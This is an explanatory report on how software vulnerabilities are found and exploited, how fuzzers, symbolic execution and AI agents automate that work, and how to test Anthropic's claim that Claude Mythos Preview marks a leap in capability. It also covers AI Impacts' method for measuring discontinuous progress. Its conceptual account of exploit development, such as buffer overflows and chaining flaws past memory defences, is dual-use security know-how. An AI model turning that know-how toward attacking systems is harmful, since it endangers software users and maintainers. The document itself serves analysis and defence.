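# Machine learning in software vulnerability research, and how to judge whether AI capability has jumped

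## How software flaws are found and exploited, and why a claimed leap is hard to judge

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program do what its security rules forbid. Vulnerability research means finding these flaws and working out what an attacker could do with them. Companies, governments, academics and criminals all look for vulnerabilities, and the defenders among them hope to repair a flaw before anybody uses it. Researchers have automated parts of the search for decades, first with programs that feed random input to other programs, later with machine learning, and in the last few years with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

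On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and described its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as a leap. Some security professionals doubted that. Who is right depends a good deal on which part of the work is meant, because a flaw has to pass several different tests between the time someone first suspects it and the time a fix is installed.

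### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose a program displays picture files, each of which may carry a caption along with a number giving the caption's length. The programmer set aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption but forgot to check that number, so a 500-byte caption overwrites whatever the program stores in the adjacent memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. It is typical of C and C++, the languages in which most operating systems and browsers are written. *SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018) points out that in these languages the programmer alone has to ensure that every memory access is valid.

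Discovery means finding a flaw that nobody, or at least none of the defenders, knew about. The flaw is a zero-day while the program's maintainers remain unaware of it. An expert starts with the code that takes in data from strangers, and asks which values a stranger controls and whether the program checks them before use. The path from the length number to the copying of the caption might be ten lines long in the picture viewer, but a similar path in a browser may run through dozens of files. The expert succeeds at this stage by identifying a specific place in the code and a specific reason to think it is wrong. This is still only a suspicion, because the expert may have overlooked an earlier check that makes the code safe, in which case the report is a false positive.

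To show that the flaw is real, the expert writes an input that triggers it, called a proof of concept. In this example, the input is a picture with a caption that is far too long, and it succeeds if the viewer crashes every time it opens the file. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), explains that a proof of concept establishes that an attacker can reach the bug. It doesn't show whether the attacker could do any harm with it.

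Someone then has to assess the flaw's severity, which depends on who can deliver the malicious picture, whether the victim has to do anything, and what the attacker would gain. If the viewer runs on one person's laptop and merely crashes, the flaw is minor. If a website uses the same code to shrink pictures that strangers upload, the missing check may expose the site's server to anyone. A good assessment is one that a second expert would reach independently, but this stage leaves more room for opinion than the others. Reading the code can also mislead. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post on the new model, describes an overflow that a careful reader might have dismissed because compilers normally add a guard against that kind of attack. Only an attempt to exploit it showed that the guard was missing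 from that stretch of code.

An exploit is a working method that turns the flaw into unauthorised access or control. The expert now has to make the spilled bytes do something useful for an attacker, rather than just crash the viewer, despite the defences of a modern system. One defence, address space layout randomisation, randomises where things are in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what they are overwriting. A single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as a read or a write, and Carlini and colleagues note that neither is much use alone when all the defences are on. Exploit writers therefore chain several flaws together. To demonstrate success, the expert runs their own code on the target or reads forbidden data, with the defences switched on and preferably at the first attempt.

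ExploitBench, a test that Cheng and colleagues describe, also gives credit for partial success. It splits exploit development into 16 capabilities, and software checks each one separately. The highest is running any code the attacker chooses.

The last steps are the report and the patch. The expert privately sends the maintainers a report with the proof of concept and agrees to say nothing in public for a while. Carlini and colleagues set a limit of 90 plus 45 days for the flaws in their post. The maintainers reproduce the crash, write a fix and release it, often with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a common mistake is to "patch the exploit", which blocks one route to the flaw but leaves others open. In the viewer, another route might be a second function that reads captions from an older file format.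 A patch succeeds if it closes every route without breaking or slowing the program, and if users install it. Until they do, the patch also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Security people call a known flaw that is still open on many machines an N-day.

### What the standard tools find and miss

No tool can do the first of these jobs perfectly. CSET points to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. Having no path to an exploitable state is such a property, so every technique in use makes some compromise.

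Fuzzing is running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the term to 1990, when it described a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. Software that expects a picture rejects random characters early, so most modern fuzzers use coverage guidance. *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* (2024) explains this method using AFL, a widely used fuzzer. When the target is compiled, AFL inserts code that records which parts of the program each run reaches. It then alters valid inputs, called seeds, and runs the program on the results. Any altered input that reaches new code becomes a seed, and the cycle repeats. In the viewer, one alteration might switch captions on and reach the caption code for the first time. A later alteration of the same file might then inflate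 the length and crash the program.

Fuzzers are good at finding this sort of flaw, and each crash comes with an input that reproduces it. They do worse where a program requires an exact value. If the viewer reads captions only after a particular four-byte marker, and no seed contains that marker, a random guess hits it about once in 4.3 billion tries. Fuzzers also miss flaws that don't cause a crash. A login page that admits people without a password does nothing that a fuzzer would recognize as an error, which is why Carlini and colleagues consider such logic bugs much harder to search for automatically. OSS-Fuzz, a free service, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, but GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that even projects that joined years ago can still contain serious vulnerabilities despite this fuzzing.

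Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. A rule such as "flag every copy whose length comes from the file" would catch the missing check in seconds, even in code that no test has ever run. It might also flag safe copies because the check sits in another function. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested three well-known analysers, in seven configurations, on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired snapshots of C and C++ projects. The score was in effect the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot drew more warnings than a randomly chosen repaired one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Every configuration scored between 0.495 and 0.526. Newer releases of one analyser, CodeQL, flagged more of the vulnerable code, but also more of the repaired code, by a similar amount. The scoring crudely counted any warning in the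 files that the repair touched as a hit, but this makes the tools look better at catching flaws than they were. A survey of 246 analysers, *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), found claims of detecting even one exploitable vulnerability for only 11.8% of them, though some of the others may never have been checked for this.

Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that reach a given point in the program. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a function with two inputs, *a* and *b*, that fails for very few of their possible values. The tool follows each branch and records the condition for taking it. On the failing branch, the conditions are *a* ≠ 0, *b* = 0 and 2(*a* + *b*) − 4 = 0, and an equation solver returns *a* = 2, *b* = 0. This method easily finds the four-byte marker that defeats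 a fuzzer. The survey also reports that symbolic execution found nearly 30% of the bugs discovered by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7, and that Microsoft's other methods had missed these bugs.

The number of branches in a program limits symbolic execution. Thirty independent yes-or-no choices already make more than a billion paths, and loops add more. Solvers also handle some kinds of arithmetic poorly, and calls to the operating system lead outside the code the analysis can follow. Practical tools mix in ordinary runs with real values, but they miss some paths. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still treats the explosion of paths and the difficulty of solving constraints as central research problems.

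A sanitizer is a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, and so confirms that a reported bug is real. Without one, the viewer might overrun its 64 bytes slightly, damage nothing important and keep running. AddressSanitizer, the best known, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and reports any access that lands in one. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) reports that this takes 1.5 to 3 times the normal processor time, with a similar increase in memory. The same paper notes that AddressSanitizer can miss an access that jumps past the forbidden zone, and that it misses an overflow from one field into another within the same block. A more basic limit, which Song and colleagues stress, is that a sanitizer checks only the current run, so a person or another program must still supply the input that triggers the flaw.

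### What a language-model agent adds

An agent is a language model that uses tools repeatedly to pursue a task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks its output. Glazunov and Brand (June 2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, hoped that a model used this way might reproduce a human researcher's systematic method and so find flaws that fuzzing cannot.

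Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic's simple scaffold for Mythos Preview, which places the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the agent then start on different files, each essentially told to find a vulnerability. An agent reads the code, runs the program to test any suspicions, adds debugging code where that helps, and either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with a proof of concept. A final agent is asked whether each reported bug is real and interesting, to filter out bugs that would affect almost nobody.

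Much of this relies on older tools, now run by AI agents. CSET describes agents that build a program, write the small test driver that a fuzzer needs, run the fuzzer, read the crashes and adjust, work that used to take up an expert's time. The older tools could not compare code with its purpose. A model can start from the fact that a login function should admit only authorised users and look for a way round it, even if nothing crashes. But a sanitizer cannot check such a finding. Carlini and colleagues say AddressSanitizer can be used to check their model's reports of memory errors perfectly, and concede that they have nothing comparable for logic bugs.

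It is also harder to tell what caused an improvement, because an agent's result depends on the model, the scaffold, the tools and the number of attempts. To an outside observer, a better scaffold, better tools or more attempts can look like a better model.

### Why discovery and exploitation need separate verdicts

A fuzzer can find thousands of crashes, but it doesn't write exploits. Language models can have a similar gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". They later compared Mythos Preview with this earlier model.

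Tests can hide the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerable build of the target and the patch that fixed it, so the model doesn't have to locate the flaw. A high score is therefore evidence about exploit development but not about discovery. Counts of newly found flaws can also mislead, because an organisation that pays for ten times as many runs will probably report more flaws even if the tool hasn't changed.

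The two abilities also carry different risks. An attacker who is good only at exploits can work from published patches without discovering any flaws, while a defender who is good only at discovery can still get flaws repaired. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research institute that tracks AI progress, judges the two separately for similar reasons. Unusually, it counts finding an input that crashes a program as exploit development, whereas Cheng and colleagues would count it as a proof of concept, so any comparison of their figures has to allow for the difference. The two abilities are still connected, because a working exploit is the best possible proof that a reported flaw is real. A system that gets better at exploits may therefore send maintainers fewer false alarms even if it finds no additional flaws.

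### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic made its claim in two documents on the same day. The public announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" in finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them, and that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at both. It reported thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues called this a watershed for security and added that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for such work; the ability had come with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

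Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's claim at the time. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes for some of them. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it lets anyone who later sees the document confirm that it has not changed.

Anthropic also kept the model off general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It gave them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations. By 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered vetted security professionals three tiers of access, covering later models such as Claude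 Mythos 5.1. Because access was restricted, most people with an opinion about Mythos Preview could not run it for the first months.

Commentators offered opinions anyway, and they disagreed. The software developer Simon Willison wrote the same day that the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). The headline of WVU E-News' *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026), on an essay by Mohammad Ahmad, gives a cooler view. The UK government's AI Security Institute called the model "a step up" in an evaluation carried by OODA Loop (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*), but noted that performance in the field had already been improving rapidly. Engineers who had used the model on their own code also disagreed. Epoch AI quotes the lead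 maintainer of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, who saw no evidence that the model found issues to a more advanced degree than earlier tools had, while Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated it as good as elite security researchers.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. A model can match an elite researcher and still find few new flaws in a single library that earlier tools had already searched well. Anthropic mostly compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, its next-best model. A wide gap between those two models is not enough to establish a discontinuity, which is an advance well above what the earlier trend predicted.

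## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" is hard to prove wrong as it stands. If a critic finds an earlier system that did something similar, a defender can reply that the leap was in cost, autonomy, or the quality of the exploit. To be testable, the claim has to name a quantity, a baseline, a date and the size of the improvement, preferably before anyone looks at the results.

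Here is an invented version that could be proved wrong: "On 7 April 2026, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 60% of a fixed set of known flaws, at a fixed cost per attempt. No earlier system from any company had passed 20%, and at the previous rate of improvement nobody would have reached 60% for another year." An outsider could refute this by rerunning the test and getting 30%, by finding that a rival scored 50% in February, or by showing that earlier scores were rising fast enough to reach 60% by June.

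Choosing the quantity to measure needs the most care. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology, gives the example of the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton. A better gin might increase the amount of cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, increase the amount each worker gins in a day, or lower the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton. These measures needn't improve together. In security, the counterparts might be the number of exploits written in a laboratory with some defences turned off, the number of flaws that maintainers confirm in a month, and the cost of finding one flaw.

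The baseline consists of the best earlier result by anyone and the rate at which that best result had been improving. Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.6 supplies only the first, and only if no other company had a better system. The choice of date matters because a company may have had a model running for some time before announcing it. An analyst can date systems by announcement or by first working version, but has to use the same rule for the older systems.

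### Measuring the size in years

AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump as the time by which it beat the earlier trend. Its researchers first pick a metric and collect the best known value at each date. For each new point, they then decide what the trend had looked like up to that moment. They usually treat it as either linear or exponential, and take the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch they consider relevant. The size follows from

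size = (progress since the last point ÷ past yearly rate) − years elapsed.

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the calculation subtracts elapsed time, the discontinuity is zero if a metric stays flat for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress at once.

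For an exponential trend, the same calculation works in doublings:

size = (doublings since the last point × doubling time) − time elapsed.

Suppose a quantity that normally doubles every two years goes from 100 to 1,600 in one year. That is four doublings, which would normally take eight years, so it reached 1,600 seven years early. Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, gives a much more extreme case. The power of explosives per unit of weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then doubled more than eleven times with the first nuclear weapons. Two doublings in 1,100 years is one every 550 years, so eleven would have taken at least 6,050 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a similar figure of about 7,000 years.

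The choice between a straight line and an exponential can greatly change the size of a jump. With a straight line through the same history of explosives, the nuclear jump is more than three million years. It is clearly a jump either way, but other cases are less certain. Nuño Sempere, who independently studied records for travelling round the world, reports in *Discontinuous Progress* that a straight-line extrapolation gives about four discontinuities. Under one of his curved models, the first cosmonaut's flight is only a year away from the predicted value, though that model eventually predicts negative travel times.

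### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 case studies and reports 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can move several metrics.

Many of these jumps were less impressive than their size in years suggests. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point can land far from the best guess without being surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the ones that did "robust". Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust, and ten events accounted for all of those that were also large. These events include nuclear weapons and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables.

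Some famous advances in AI do not pass the ten-year bar. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, did not pass it for error rate, although the earlier trend covered only two years of the contest. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 passed it either. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts a jump in chess ratings in 2007 at a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate, which was a real departure from the trend but too small to pass.

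AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of things that might have been discontinuous, some of them through a bounty, and chose metrics partly for how likely they looked to contain a jump. It therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Even among these favourable cases, about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. That low rate is a reason to ask for good evidence when a company says it has produced one, but not a reason to dismiss the claim, particularly as a more modest jump could still matter a great deal.

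### Whether ten years is the right bar for AI

AI Impacts applied its ten-year and hundred-year bars to trends that mostly ran for decades or centuries. If a capability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or a billionfold increase, and a hundred years is three hundred doublings. No plausible AI system could pass either test, so we can't tell from a failure whether the system was a leap.

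One replacement is to count how many doublings a result is ahead of the trend. Suppose the last record was 60, the quantity doubles every four months, and a new system scores 480 four months later. The trend predicted 120, so the result is two doublings, or eight months, ahead. Eight months is longer than Anthropic's 135-day disclosure limit, and it is a serious loss of time for anyone who has to get software repaired.

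Measuring a jump in doublings has problems too. A score that stops at 100% cannot keep doubling, and two doublings in the number of exploits may matter much less than two in the difficulty of the targets. It also helps to know how far earlier results strayed from the trend. A result two doublings above the trend is ordinary if earlier results often missed by that much, but if they all fell within half a doubling, it is at least four times as far from the trend as any of them. This comparison puts a number on what AI Impacts leaves to a researcher's judgement in its robustness test, but it needs a reasonable number of earlier results, because five or six give only a guess at the usual scatter.

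Anyone claiming a jump in AI capability in 2026 should state how many months ahead of the trend it is, then compare that lead with the scatter around the trend. They should decide in advance how large a lead counts as a jump, based on what people need the time for. AI Impacts doesn't assess a point with fewer than two earlier points, because there is no trend to compare it with, and the same minimum applies here.

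### Four different things that people call a leap

Suppose someone counts how many working exploits the best available system writes on a fixed budget, and repeats the count every six months. The figures below are invented. In each case, the count doubles at every reading up to the fourth.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
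| Lasting change of rate | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 | 5,120 |
| Smooth trend that crosses a threshold at 150 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Smooth trend that surprises forecasters | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| What those forecasters expected | | | | | 100 | 120 | 140 |

In a one-off jump, progress skips ahead and then returns to its old pace. The fifth reading is 320 instead of the predicted 160, which puts it six months ahead of the trend. Later readings stay six months ahead, so defenders lose six months only once.

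A lasting change of rate is worse for them, because the lead keeps growing. The number now quadruples every six months, and by the seventh reading it is a year and a half ahead of the old trend. But at the fifth reading the two cases look the same, so AI Impacts waits for two discontinuities in a row before adopting a faster trend. By that rule, nobody could have known on 7 April 2026 whether Mythos Preview had changed the rate of progress, even if its results were far above the trend.

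Jumps and changes of rate often occur together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports that 15 of the trends had a fairly sharp change of rate, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. One material discovered in 1987 was also a 140-year jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until around the arrival of jet-propelled cars and by 164 a year afterwards, but it had no jump of more than ten years when measured against the linear trend through all the records. So a technology can speed up a great deal without a discontinuity, at least by AI Impacts' measure.

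A threshold is a level at which something important changes. In the table, it might be 150 exploits, the point at which an attacker starts to earn more than the system costs to run. The number reaches 160 exactly when the trend predicted, so the discontinuity is zero, but the attacks still begin. Anthropic's statement that models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans is a threshold claim. It could be true of a system exactly on trend, and anyone watching the trend could have prepared for it.

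The last row of the table shows forecasters who added 20 exploits at each reading while the real number doubled, so they expected 100 and got 160. Their surprise came from their forecasting method, which makes it weak evidence about the technology. Someone who last looked at AI security tools in 2024 could likewise be astonished by a 2026 system that is on trend.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. A claim of a one-off jump needs a well-measured trend and one good result, while a claim that the rate has changed also needs later results. A threshold claim requires knowing where the threshold is and whether the system has crossed it. A claim of surprise needs forecasts written down beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute sees Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. That view is compatible with a small jump or with a threshold crossed on a steep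 trend.

### The dispute over continuous progress

People who work on AI risk have argued for years about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention preparing the way for the next. His opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects AI to become powerful much more suddenly.

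Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. AI Impacts quotes two that measure different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time AI takes to go from minor to overwhelming influence, which is minutes to days in a "fast takeoff" and decades or centuries in a "slow" one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

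Christiano's version allows for very rapid change. A calculation in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, assumes that AI can fully substitute for human workers and that its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from twice human output to four times. Four years before AI reaches 100%, it produces about 1% of what humans do, so AI alone almost doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. By Christiano's test, this is a slow takeoff. It is also continuous in AI Impacts' sense, since the growth rate of AI output never changes.

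Christiano expects continuity mainly because somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of something a little earlier, and the worse version is usually almost as useful. He accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky replies that small differences in design can have huge effects. In a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons sets off the next, the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. He also thinks that people can always find precursors to a breakthrough afterwards, and that finding them proves very little. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts start from the historical record and consider the base rate of large jumps low. They are unconvinced by the arguments that AI will be different, but they call it an open question.

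Finding an earlier system that did part of what Mythos Preview does doesn't show that progress was continuous, since almost every invention has partial predecessors. Mythos Preview could also have a sudden effect on the world without a jump in underlying ability. An exploit that nearly works is useless to an attacker, so a small improvement in skill can turn a harmless crash into a break-in.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed in 2021 about progress in the board game Go, which had been measured. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. He put AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, a jump of 11 years. But he thought that faster hardware accounted for some of it and that the ratings exaggerated the rest, and his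 estimates of the jump during the conversation ranged from about five years to about ten. Yudkowsky was uneasy about the unit Christiano had started with, handicap stones, because someone might have picked it in hindsight to make progress look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before the result. The graph, at least, could not have been drawn to fit AlphaZero, which is why it helps to choose the metric early.

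### How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram. AI Impacts found no clear sign that they improved the cost-effectiveness of explosives at all, although it considers that evidence weak. A general concerned with how much explosive power one aircraft could carry and a treasury official concerned with cost could therefore have reasonably disagreed about whether the bomb was a leap.

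The first transatlantic telegraph cable is a similar case. For a short message, it was 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Exploit tests can also show large gains on small, well-isolated programs and none on a browser, or the reverse.

A metric can also jump because it doesn't count progress below some minimum. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but this didn't affect the speed record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic until one could fly far enough to cross it. When one did, the record rose by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI scores can jump in the same way when tests give no credit for a partly finished attack.

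Anyone with enough freedom to choose the metric can find a jump. AI Impacts gives a deliberately silly example, weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from one grocery store, around the time her household discovered that the store was the cheapest. The researchers excluded metrics like this, along with any that closely copied a metric already known to contain a jump. The problem can be subtler in AI announcements. AlphaZero may have been a discontinuous advance in playing several games with one system, but AI Impacts asks whether anybody had previously put effort into that. If nobody had, even a large advance may have been easy.

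Jumps were also more common in metrics further from the technology's purpose. The 16 trends that AI Impacts classes as "product features", such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day, averaged about 0.3. Six trends are too few to settle the matter. Still, a sudden rise in the number of exploits for a single program deserves less weight than an equally large rise in the ability to break into well-defended systems generally.

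Broad metrics can also obscure a large change in one area. Suppose one operating system accounts for 2% of the serious flaws reported worldwide each year, and a new AI system increases the number found there tenfold. The worldwide total rises by only 18%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation between years. The practical solution is to choose one narrow metric and one broad one before the results come in, and to report both.

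### Three families of evidence

The usual measures of capability fall into three groups. Benchmark performance is the best suited to a claim that evidence can count against, because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, so an analyst can compare several systems on the same tasks and work out the trend. A claim that benchmark performance has jumped fails if the new score lies within the usual scatter, or if the trend would have reached that score within a few weeks anyway.

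The formula breaks down for a novel capability, one that no earlier system had. Going from zero to one counts as infinitely many years of progress at the old rate, and this happens whenever anyone makes the first of anything, as with the number of Xootr scooters in the world on the first day of production, an example from AI Impacts. AI Impacts handles such cases separately and argues that an important new ability should also show up in some broader measure that people had already been improving. The first AI system to write a certain kind of browser exploit would then need to be compared with everything that could already produce one, including human experts. A claim of novelty fails if an earlier tool did the same thing under comparable conditions, or if the capability is new only because the task is described very narrowly.

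The remaining kind of evidence is change in working practice: whether maintainers fix more flaws, whether security teams hand over work they used to do themselves, and whether attackers move faster. This evidence is the closest to what people care about, but also the slowest to appear and the hardest to interpret. Penicillin was a major medical advance and an important treatment for syphilis, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress in American syphilis deaths. Treatments had already been improving. If security work did not change suddenly, that would therefore be weak evidence against a jump in Mythos Preview's capability, but strong evidence against a claim that the model had already transformed the field.

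## The baseline before language models: fuzzers, automatic exploitation and learned detectors

By 2022, when chatbots built on large language models reached the general public, automated tools were already finding thousands of software flaws a year. A few research systems could write simple exploits without help, and researchers had spent well over a decade training models to recognise dangerous code. A later system has to beat that record to count as a leap in capability. Fuzzers did most of what their developers promised, but many of the impressive figures reported for machine learning fell when others checked them.

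### Fuzzing as a public service

Michał Zalewski, a security engineer, released AFL in 2013 and made coverage-guided fuzzing easy enough for programmers with no training in security. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, credit AFL with finding hundreds of bugs in popular programs. They also cite a 24-hour comparison by the developers of Driller, a hybrid that runs AFL and turns to symbolic execution when AFL gets stuck. On one collection of programs, AFL found 68 bugs and the symbolic execution tool angr found 16. Driller found 77, only nine more than AFL alone.

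Google started OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to do this kind of testing continuously for open-source projects. A project's maintainers write small test drivers that pass the fuzzer's input to the functions they want tested. Google's machines build the latest version of the project, run several fuzzers on it with sanitizers, and send the maintainers a private report of each new crash with the input that caused it. After a fix, the service runs the same input again to check that the crash has gone. Because the testing is continuous, it often catches a flaw soon after a programmer introduces it.

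Five months after launching OSS-Fuzz, Google reported that it had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By July 2022, the total was more than 40,500 bugs in 650 projects. In February 2023, Google reported 28,000 bugs and 8,900 vulnerabilities across 850 projects, but these figures covered only those that OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers find and fix. Because the counts measure different things, anyone comparing a new AI system with OSS-Fuzz should check which one they are using. By any of these counts, finding memory errors in widely used C and C++ code had become routine.

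OSS-Fuzz still depends on people to write drivers and deal with crashes. A fuzzer can reach only the code that a driver calls. If an image library has a driver for opening files but none for saving them, the fuzzer won't test the saving code, however long it runs. When a fuzzer finds a crash, somebody has to work out what went wrong, decide how serious it is and write the fix.

### Exploits written by programs

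David Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University introduced AEG (automatic exploit generation) in 2011. It used symbolic execution to search a program's source code for a memory error, then added a condition to the equations requiring the input to give an attacker control over what the program did next. If the solver found an input that met all the conditions, AEG tried it on the real program. The group ran AEG on 14 open-source projects and obtained 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unreported flaws.

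AEG could produce a working attack from source code fifteen years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it covered only two well-understood kinds of flaw and did not try to get past defences such as address space layout randomisation. The group's next system, Mayhem (2012), analysed compiled programs directly, without source code. It found 29 exploitable flaws in Linux and Windows software, two of them previously undocumented. Both systems relied on symbolic execution, which scales poorly to large programs.

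DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, then paid for a much more ambitious test. Seven machines competed without human help in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in Las Vegas in August 2016. Each received programs that were new to it and had to find their flaws, demonstrate those flaws against its rivals' copies, and repair its own copies without breaking or slowing them. The winner was a new machine, also called Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, a company that members of the Carnegie Mellon group had founded. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution and earned its team $2 million.

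The contest's targets were much simpler than real software. The organisers wrote the programs specially and ran them on a stripped-down operating system with seven system calls, the requests a program can make of the operating system. Linux has more than 300. A machine could also score without taking over its target. It could either show that it controlled both where the program went next and one of the processor's registers, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory. In ExploitBench's terms, this is closer to an intermediate capability than to running any code the attacker chooses.

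Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in that year's capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, and came last. The organisers used the Cyber Grand Challenge's simplified platform so that the machine could take part. The human teams were some of the best in the world, but the best automatic system of 2016 was still worse than good human experts, even in an environment designed for machines.

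Later research automated smaller pieces of the work on more realistic targets. In a large program, an overflow is useful to an attacker only if something worth overwriting sits next to the overflowed buffer in memory, and arranging this by hand is slow. Sean Heelan, Tom Melham and Daniel Kroening at the University of Oxford automated the search for a suitable arrangement. Their 2018 system, SHRIKE, combined fragments of code from the test suite of PHP, a language many websites use, until it produced the arrangement requested by an exploit writer, who still designed the exploit. Their next system, Gollum (2019), automated more of the process and produced exploits from ten vulnerabilities in the PHP and Python interpreters, five of which had no public exploit. Gollum started with a known flaw and an input that triggered it, so its results are evidence only about exploit development.

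### Machine learning inside the fuzzer

A fuzzer produces a huge record of which inputs reached which code. Each input is already labelled with its result, so the record looks like ideal training data for machine learning. Some early work tried to learn input formats. A PDF reader quickly rejects random bytes, and the PDF specification runs to more than 1,300 pages. People can write the format's rules as a grammar for a fuzzer to generate files from, but this is tedious and error-prone. *Learn&Fuzz* (Godefroid, Peleg and Singh, 2017) instead trained a neural network to learn the rules from examples.

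Their network learned to predict the next character in about 63,000 PDF objects, the pieces of formatted text that make up a PDF file. It could then write new objects one character at a time. The researchers attached these to ordinary PDF files and opened the results in the reader built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The reader accepted about 70% to 97% of the files as well formed, depending on how the researchers trained the network and sampled from it.

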